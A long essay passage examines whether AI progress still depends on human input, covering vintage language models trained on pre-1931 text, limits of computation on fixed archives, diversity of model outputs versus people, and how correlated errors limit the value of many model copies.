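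Alpöge also contributed a lot. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a toy setting to one where two ideas might work together. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He may be right, but one collaboration can't establish this, because nobody knows what Claude would have done with a different partner or none. Credit is hard to divide even in smaller cases. The research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains a benchmark of open problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the AI clearly contributed the core ideas.

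A sceptic could reply that the systems only recombine what people wrote. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* gives this view some support. He mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics and found that the Riemann proof draws on 12 of them, more than any other proof. When one of its steps uses another, the two belong to different fields 29% of the time, which is also the highest share. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Software sorted the steps into fields, and five proofs are too few to generalise from. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, by contrast, credits OpenAI's papers with clever new ideas that people have yet to understand.

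Even if the sceptic is right about the ingredients, the conclusions are new. The literature did not contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and before November nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. It is still uncertain how much the systems depended on the literature. In principle, a program could do without it by listing all possible proofs in order of length, which would eventually reach every provable theorem. But with 20 symbols there are about 10¹³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 symbols, and the Riemann proof is vastly longer than that. The literature greatly reduced the searching the systems had to do. AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can learn Go without such help, but none of the results of 2026 came from a system that had to rediscover mathematics.

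### Where computation stops

The data-processing inequality applies in full to facts that could have been otherwise, such as which birds live in a particular valley. Processing existing data can't add information about such facts, so someone or something has to observe the birds. Those observations would still be needed under an idea that Finzi and colleagues mention, in which a large enough computer replaces natural data altogether by simulating the processes that generate it, because a simulation of the valley has to start with the birds that are actually there.

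Pure mathematics also has a limit. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent system of axioms there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. Suppose that the axioms and a routine that searches through all proofs take up 3,000 bits, and that the system could prove that some string has a complexity above 4,000. A program could then search for the first such proof and print the string it mentions. This program would be only slightly longer than 3,000 bits, since writing the number 4,000 adds just 12. The string's complexity would therefore be well below 4,000, which contradicts the proof. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Almost all million-bit strings are far more complex than that, but the system can't prove this for any of them.

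To go beyond this limit, a reasoner needs new axioms. Asking people to do the proving would not help if they reason from the same axioms, because they face the same limit. But the reasoner could get new input by tossing a coin a million times, recording the results, and adding the axiom that this string has a complexity above 900,000. The chance that the axiom is false is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the old system could never have proved it.

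That axiom would be of little use to a mathematician. Useful axioms are harder to find, and mathematicians judge candidates partly by their consequences. A computer can derive those consequences too, but it would also need a standard for deciding which of them count in an axiom's favour.

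## Is a fixed archive of human writing enough, or must new material keep coming?

Whether a fixed archive is enough depends on whether the missing material is a fact that arose after the archive closed or an idea that the archive could support but doesn't contain. An archive that closed at the end of 1930 would not contain the result of the 1936 US presidential election, and nobody could have worked it out by reading. It would also lack Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, but an engineer might have arrived at the design from what was already in print.

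The data-processing inequality implies that no computation on a fixed archive can supply facts that arose after it was compiled. Whether the archive is enough to produce new ideas is a harder question. Researchers have begun to study it with vintage models, language models trained only on text from before a chosen date.

### A model from 1930

Telling a modern model to behave as if the year were 1930 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is indirectly connected to the question, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Researchers therefore train vintage models from scratch.

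In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. To test how well it predicted later events, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times and measured its surprise in bits per byte, which is the usual prediction penalty converted to bits and divided by the length of the text. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

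Some of that rise may come from new words and names, so the test needs a modern model for comparison. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues ran a similar test in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Vintage models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, went further and varied the archive itself. He trained small models on classical Chinese books and tested them on court annals compiled later, dividing each model's surprise by that of a modern model. With an archive meant to end in 1840, this relative surprise was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. When he added later court records to the archive, the figure fell to 1.16. The two models' results began to differ for events in the 1820s, where the added records start, so the new records helped with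 the years they covered. Earlier research reviewed in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) suggests that a larger model would not have been a substitute for new records, because language models get worse on text from after their training period and scale alone doesn't fix this.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could learn something that didn't exist in 1930. They showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the example was a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This took some grasp of how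 to reverse an operation, but it is far from inventing a programming language.

### Leaks from the future

If later text gets into the training data, a model may appear to discover something it has only memorized. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because old books often have modern introductions or footnotes, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date.

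Liu's first attempt went wrong because his software dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. It assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. When given the names of the Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model began to write the name of the next one. After he rebuilt the archive, he still found at least four books that appeared to be too recent, as well as a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of his tests of the finished model revealed this contamination, so a vintage model can pass such tests even when its training data includes later text.

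Turning a vintage model into a chatbot creates another way for modern influence to leak in. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and after this training the smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues partly avoided the problem by building every training answer from words in a pre-1913 source, plus a short list of common function words.

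### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

In a more detailed version of the test, experts choose a historical breakthrough and assemble the knowledge that preceded it. They tell the system which problem scientists of the time were trying to solve, without pointing to the clues that later turned out to matter. The system can ask for experiments, and the experts supply any results that scientists of the period could have obtained. The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

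Hassabis's version tests whether the archive is enough. The detailed version lets the system request fresh data, so a pass might show only that an archive and a laboratory together are enough. The experts also choose the problem in that version.

Michael Hla, an independent developer, has tried something like this on a small scale. He trained a model with 3.29 billion parameters on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity. It occasionally answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla considers the model too small for real reasoning. He also chose the experiments with hindsight, and the model's correct answers, scattered among many wrong ones, do not yet amount to a theory. He later released a version trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905.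 According to its model card, mhla's *GPT-1905*, its training data covers Max Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon.

### Too small to fail informatively

These failures are weak evidence because the models also fail at far easier tasks. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

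| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model does no better than guessing on the harder questions, so we wouldn't expect it to discover relativity, whatever its training data contained.

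Poor data explains part of the weakness. Software has to transcribe old text from scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

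The obvious reply is to build larger vintage models. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training one comparable to GPT-3, planned to release it that summer, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. The models that followed in October were for other languages, and Liu's has less than a tenth of talkie's parameters. Even a trillion tokens would be about a thirtieth of DeepSeek-V4's training data. Rewriting the old text could provide more training data, but a modern rewriter might introduce modern knowledge.

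*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recognising and producing when it tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Vintage models did best when the test measured which of several given answers each model rated most probable, but commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers.

A success would be more informative than a failure. If a small model derived general relativity from a clean archive ending in 1911, we would know that the archive was enough. We have not yet seen a success or a fair trial.

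### The argument that language models can't jump

Some researchers think a larger vintage model would fail too. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, bases his argument on the history of general relativity and on the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. Induction finds a rule from many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising.

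Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein could not have found general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that improves by reducing its prediction errors would have improved very little by replacing Newton's theory.

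Einstein couldn't have deduced the theory either, because he lacked the premises. Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly do the deductive part. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's in weak gravity.

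The missing step was abduction. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that the two situations were physically equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein was drawing on a bodily sense of falling, which language models lack.

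I think the argument about error signals is the strongest part, since it explains why more computing power might not help a system that only tries to predict its data. But a system could also search the archive for unexplained coincidences. Physicists before Einstein, for example, knew that all bodies fall alike but couldn't explain why. Zahavy himself thinks a model could detect the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light. The search would be hard but not impossible. In reply to the related point that a unified theory is simpler, Zahavy notes that Einstein worked through years of more complicated equations before he reached one.

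AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 also make it risky to infer a permanent limit from what models couldn't do in January. Those results don't refute Zahavy, because the systems mostly worked on conjectures that people had already stated, while Einstein had no stated conjecture to work on.

There is better evidence that current systems are weaker at explaining data than at predicting it. In *EurekaBench* (2026), agents carry out long experiments in six fields, from neuroscience to plasma physics, and look for mechanisms that explain what they observe. The agents' mechanisms predicted data more accurately than those of human scientists, but yielded far fewer of the 306 scientific insights that experts had listed. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) see the same pattern in physics as a whole. Early programs looked for explicit equations, while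 prominent recent systems predict the weather or protein shapes without stating any law. They found no example of AI producing a new mathematical framework comparable to calculus or field theory. But they attribute the trend to what people have chosen to build, so it could change.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes simulated worlds in which a system can act and observe the consequences, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift. His argument is about the limits of text, so if he is right, new human writing would have the same limits as existing writing.

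### New facts can lead to new ideas

Facts and ideas aren't fully separate, because a new observation may make an unproven idea plausible. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) study this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* through monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

The reasoning starts with a way to estimate what a sample has missed. Suppose 30 species appear exactly once in 1,000 birdwatching records. The chance that the next record shows a new species is then roughly 30/1,000, or 3%. If every species had appeared many times, we would expect few new ones. In the same way, the monofact rate m estimates how much of the truth is still missing from the training data.

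A model whose probabilities match real frequencies should give about that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. Some of these are arbitrary, and others are plausible candidates that the data supports without settling. Suppose each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, and a share ρ of the model's unseen statements are arbitrary. Leaving out sampling and calibration errors, the expected share of outputs that are discoveries, D, satisfies

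α(1 − ρ)m ≤ D ≤ βm.

With m = 3%, α = 10%, β = 50% and ρ = 50%, between 0.15% and 1.5% of outputs would be discoveries. If one candidate in ten is true, the model produces nine false candidates for each discovery, so something still has to check them.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction by training models on datasets with different monofact rates. In one task, the models proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties. In the other, they proposed changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Higher monofact rates led to more discoveries in both fields and in two families of models, and the variety of the training data didn't explain this. Training repeatedly on the same data weakened the effect.

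These discoveries are much smaller than relativity, because the researchers specified the goal and the form of the answer. Still, the experiment gives a reason to value rare records for more than the facts they contain, whether people or instruments make them.

### How much human text is left?

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted the estimate for text quality and for the benefit of training on the same text several times. They projected that developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens are about a tenth of the central estimate, though some may be synthetic.

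Reaching the end of the stock would not stop progress outright, because developers can rewrite text, use private collections or rely more on reinforcement learning. The estimate also concerns the volume of text, and keeping up with events takes very little. One sentence can report the result of an election, and a model can read that sentence through a search engine without further training, as long as someone or something has recorded the result.

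### What developers still pay for

Developers still buy both old and new human work, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train and test models, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon had agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to use its journalism.

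Some of the purchases enlarge the archive without adding new writing. According to a US court ruling from June 2025, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Old books are as new as recent writing to a model that has not been trained on them, but their supply is finite.

This spending shows that human work is useful, but not that it is indispensable. Much of the specialists' work consists of demonstrations and marking schemes, which developers may need less as models improve. But last year's news articles can't replace this year's, however good the model is.

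### Learning from experience

The strongest alternative to human writing as a source of new data is experience, meaning what a system observes after it acts. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the case for it in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human data is running out in the most important fields and can't contain discoveries people haven't made.

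David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that imitating humans can trap a system in the errors of the period its data comes from. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. To find out that a theory is wrong, a system has to make predictions, act, and observe the results. This is a good objection to relying on any fixed archive, including today's.

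Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable results. For a user who wants to get fitter, the system might use heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would state the goal and say whether the results were satisfactory, so people would still help set the standard even when sensors supply nearly all the data. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

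Automated laboratories extend this approach to chemistry and biology. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for Ginkgo's robots to test, and that the cost of making a protein outside living cells had fallen by 40%. The model could learn from each mixture without anyone writing a document about it.

Automated experiments can still lead to wrong conclusions. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The data were real but had been misinterpreted. Experience can also be slow to gather, since more computing power can't make a ten-year study of ageing finish early.

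### Facts about people

Cheaper sensors and robots could replace people as a source of most facts about the physical world, but not of facts about people themselves. A shop's till can record what customers buy without anyone writing a word, but the customers still have to make the choices it records. Other facts are difficult to get without asking, such as why someone left a job, what a patient's pain feels like or whether a family would agree to move. A model could predict the answers from the archive, and might often be right, but people change, so someone has to keep comparing the predictions with what people actually say and do.

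Some scientific work depends on such facts too. A system developing a migraine drug can measure blood flow and brain activity by machine, but it eventually has to ask patients whether their headaches have stopped.

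## Do AI systems produce less variety than people do?

People supply different ways of approaching a problem as well as facts. Suppose each of 100 attempts at a problem has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If all 100 use the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance of success is still only 2%. A developer who can run thousands of copies of a model may therefore gain more from a few new approaches than from more copies. People could supply those approaches even if each person were worse at solving problems than the model.

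### When a mixed group beats the best

Hong and Page (2004) give a well-known argument for mixed groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simple programs search for high values. A program with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four steps, then eleven. Whenever it finds a higher value, it moves there and continues checking, and it stops when none of the three checks finds one. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no program can improve on the current point.

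The table compares groups of the best individual performers with groups picked at random. Diversity is the average share of positions where two programs' rules differ.

| Group | Longest step | Best: value found | Random: value found | Best: diversity | Random: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 programs | 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 programs | 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 programs | 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 | 74% | 94% |

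The best programs have similar rules, so they tend to get stuck at the same points. However, the programs in the random groups were only slightly less able. In one run, the best program scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes no program ever makes a solution worse, none always finds the best solution, every solution except the best can be improved by some program, and one program has the best average performance. Under these conditions, there are group sizes at which a random group beats a group of top performers chosen from a larger random pool. A large random group will contain every kind of program, so it will stop only at the best solution. A large enough pool will contain so many copies of the best single program that they fill the whole group of top performers, which will then stop wherever one copy would.

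*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) shows that the theorem is false as stated, because a program might move to an equally good solution without improving on it. Thompson argues that the corrected version is trivial. For example, with six kinds of program, it might compare 50 random picks with the best 50 of 10,000, which would almost certainly all be clones of one another. Employers can't clone job applicants, so the theorem has no bearing on whom they should hire. When she reran the simulation with groups chosen for maximum diversity, they did worse than the median random group. She thinks the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

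The objection about clones is weaker for AI, because developers do run many copies of one model. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times. Copies of a language model are more flexible, since they sample at random and can divide up the work, but they may still favour the same few approaches.

Mayo-Wilson argues that the simulation, though idiosyncratic, shows that choosing the best individuals isn't always the best way to build a team. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when. The result depends heavily on the values being random. If neighbouring solutions have similar values, as in many real problems, groups of the best performers do better with the other settings unchanged. According to earlier research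 reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, ability tends to matter more in difficult mathematical or technical problems, while diversity tends to matter more in estimating quantities.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how varied models' answers are. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with sampling settings that excluded only the least probable tokens.

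The researchers used an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how alike the answers were by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, whereas random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

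In the paper's main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The answers formed just two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also tried min-p sampling, a method intended to increase variety, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models.

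Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the example, the baseline and the conclusion about training. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Some answers made several comparisons. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%, and there were many rarer comparisons. In answers from 43 of the original models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but it also understated how dominant one metaphor was. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

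Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more important. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more similar than unrelated texts even if their ideas differ completely. They therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that gave different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison still shows some repetition.

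It is still unclear whether people would repeat themselves less than models do. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so models that use it may be reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but didn't use them because they suspected that models had written most of them.

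### One model, one person and a crowd

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing human comparison. They took 390 requests, in 13 languages and with about three human answers each, from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They had 23 open-weight models answer every request 50 times.

| Source of two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
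|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were thus more alike than answers from different people, by 0.093 on average. This was true in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where the human answers were more alike. Some small models wrote incoherent text in Basque, which makes answers look more varied and may partly explain this exception.

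The larger gap of 0.200, between one model and different people, also appeared with two other embedding models and with a measure of shared character sequences. Cutting all the answers to 500 characters hardly changed this gap on the measures where the researchers tried it, so the models' longer answers don't explain it. But the researchers tested the smaller gap, 0.093, with only one embedding model. Chatbots also share stylistic habits, which could make their answers look alike even when the ideas differ.

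Comparing one model with many people makes sense for some purposes, such as studying what happens when dozens of people get ideas from the same chatbot instead of thinking of their own. But the comparison doesn't show that a model is less varied than a single person. To test that, researchers would have to ask one person the same question 50 times and erase their memory after each answer. That person might give the same answer every time. A model could easily be more varied than any individual and still less varied than a crowd.

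An AI system looking for new ideas could consult many people, so a crowd is usually a better comparison than an individual. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* describes a 2024 estimate of how many model answers it would take to match a crowd. Across 13 creative tasks, ten answers from a model were collectively as creative as eight to ten people, and after that every two additional answers matched one additional person. Model answers cost so little that this ratio would still be a good deal, but it probably wouldn't hold indefinitely if the model kept repeating the same ideas.

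### Better ideas, but fewer different ones

Ideas can become less varied without becoming worse. In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI help as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste and coping with an imaginary "sorry pandemic". Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings. The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. The AI ideas were much more novel and about equally useful.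 Single AI agents also scored higher than the human teams, averaging between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model.

This experiment suggests that people have no advantage even in producing rare, brilliant ideas. One in 20 AI ideas scored above 0.47, while one in 20 human ideas scored above 0.31. The participants weren't necessarily experts on these problems, and specialists might have done better. Ratings of individual ideas also don't measure how much the ideas differ from one another.

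Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues measured those differences in *Creative or Uncreative Partner* by randomly assigning people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). The partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects and writing short stories. Beaty explains in *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026) that the human-AI pairs listed about 12 uses per object and the human pairs about 10. The AI's ideas were about four times as long, and its advantage in originality disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

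Human pairs produced more varied ideas than pairs of a person and GPT-4o, and the difference grew as the pairs kept working together. People's own contributions were also less varied when their partner was an AI. Lai suggests that these people may have been less engaged. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models might be better partners.

These results are compatible. If a hundred people ask the same model for a business idea, each may get a better one than they would have thought of alone, while the group ends up with fewer different ideas. Asking the model is therefore reasonable for a person who needs one good idea, but repetition is a bigger problem for a system that can test a thousand.

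### Why models repeat themselves

Developers train models on many of the same web pages, and sometimes on text from one another's models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and synthetic text could explain why different models are alike, but developers disclose too little for anyone to be sure. Shared data alone doesn't explain why a single model is so repetitive, because a model that perfectly matched its training text would choose a river only as often as human writers do in the same context. Repeated training on model output can also remove variety, but preference tuning is probably a more direct cause.

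Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Robert Kirk and others, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of a model's output compared with supervised fine-tuning. If raters slightly prefer a familiar metaphor, training can lead the model to use it in place of most alternatives.

Averaging people's tastes makes this worse. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so an answer that half the raters love and half dislike may score lower than one that everybody finds acceptable. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each answer or pair of answers, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed.

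Davey and colleagues also found that models were more repetitive, relative to people, in languages they were better at translating into. This is only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that better models will automatically be more varied. In the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, which is consistent with the original finding.

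### Asking for more variety

The simplest remedy is to ask a model for several answers at once. The 750 metaphors about time give some indication of how well this might work, because 132 of the answers listed several metaphors without being asked to. Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety by the effective number of comparisons,

e^(−Σ p ln p),

where each p is the share of one comparison, such as the river. Three equally common comparisons give an effective number of 3. The result was 6.2 for all the answers but only 1.9 for those that settled on a single metaphor. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several. The models could evidently produce these alternatives, but they rarely chose them when giving just one answer. Five of the 15 models wrote most of the lists, so this is not a controlled test.

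Changing the wording of the request has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that prompt, a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings spread across rose from 13.8 to 44.8. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so much of the apparent variety may be in the wording. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers did fall, from 48% to about 35%. Because of that drop, the failure of min-p sampling doesn't prove that retraining is necessary, but the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

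In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, assigning different personas to a team of agents did not make the team more creative. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.267 for creativity with personas and 0.269 without them. The teams with personas produced more useful but less novel ideas. A persona changes the model's instructions but not its knowledge or most of its tendencies.

Using several models helps more. Davey and colleagues found that switching from one model to another lowered average similarity from 0.857 to 0.750, closing about half the gap between a single model and different people. Models with more distinct training data might close more of the gap, but combining models from the same few families is unlikely to.

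Base models avoid the effects of preference tuning. In 2025 Peter West and Christopher Potts found that base models did better than their post-trained versions at tasks that require randomness or originality. Base models are harder to use because they continue a text instead of following a request, and more of their output is useless. A developer could use a base model to generate candidates and a post-trained model or another verifier to select among them, but the selection could narrow the range again.

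### A result of current training?

Most of the gap seems to come from how developers currently train and use models. Preference tuning favours popular answers, people usually ask for one answer at a time, and many products rely on a few similar models. Developers could change all of this. The K2-Horizon developers already vary their prompts systematically to keep synthetic training data from becoming repetitive, and similar methods could make a system search more widely.

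A system can also keep searching after its first ideas fail. Claude, for example, got its result on the zeta function only after 650 failed ideas. When a model is asked for a metaphor about time, originality matters little, so its first answer is a poor guide to how widely it can search when a verifier keeps rejecting its attempts.

Differences in experience may be harder to reproduce. Beaty tells McAuliffe that people bring more varied ideas partly because they draw on their own idiosyncratic lives. Copies of a model start with the same weights and training, but they don't have to stay the same. If one copy kept learning through a year of running chemistry experiments and another through a year of advising farmers, they might approach a new problem quite differently. None of these studies compares such copies with people, so they can't show how much of the variety in human thought the copies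 would still lack.

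## Do independent human judgements correct AI errors?

Someone who thinks differently from an AI system may find answers the system would miss and may notice when one of its answers is wrong. For catching errors, a person's overall accuracy matters less than whether they are right when the system is wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

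C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If p is above one half, this probability rises with n and approaches 1. For voters who are right 60% of the time, it is 65% with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If p is below one half, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong.

The theorem depends heavily on independence. If 101 copies of a program always give the same answer, their majority is right only as often as one copy. Partly shared errors also limit the majority's accuracy. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority in a very large group will get almost every ordinary question right and almost every trap question wrong, so its accuracy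 can't exceed 80%.

People's judgements aren't perfectly independent either. Even people who decide separately tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree*.

### A thousand copies

Shared errors limit numerical estimates too. Suppose n unbiased estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

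σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Only the second term vanishes as n grows. With ρ = 0.6, averaging ten copies of a model leaves 64% of one copy's variance, and averaging a thousand leaves just over 60%. Averaging two independent estimates would leave 50%, so it would reduce variance more than averaging the thousand copies.

Adding one equally accurate outsider with independent errors would lower the variance from 60% to 37.5%, if the outsider's estimate gets 37.5% of the weight. The outsider could be a person or a different model.

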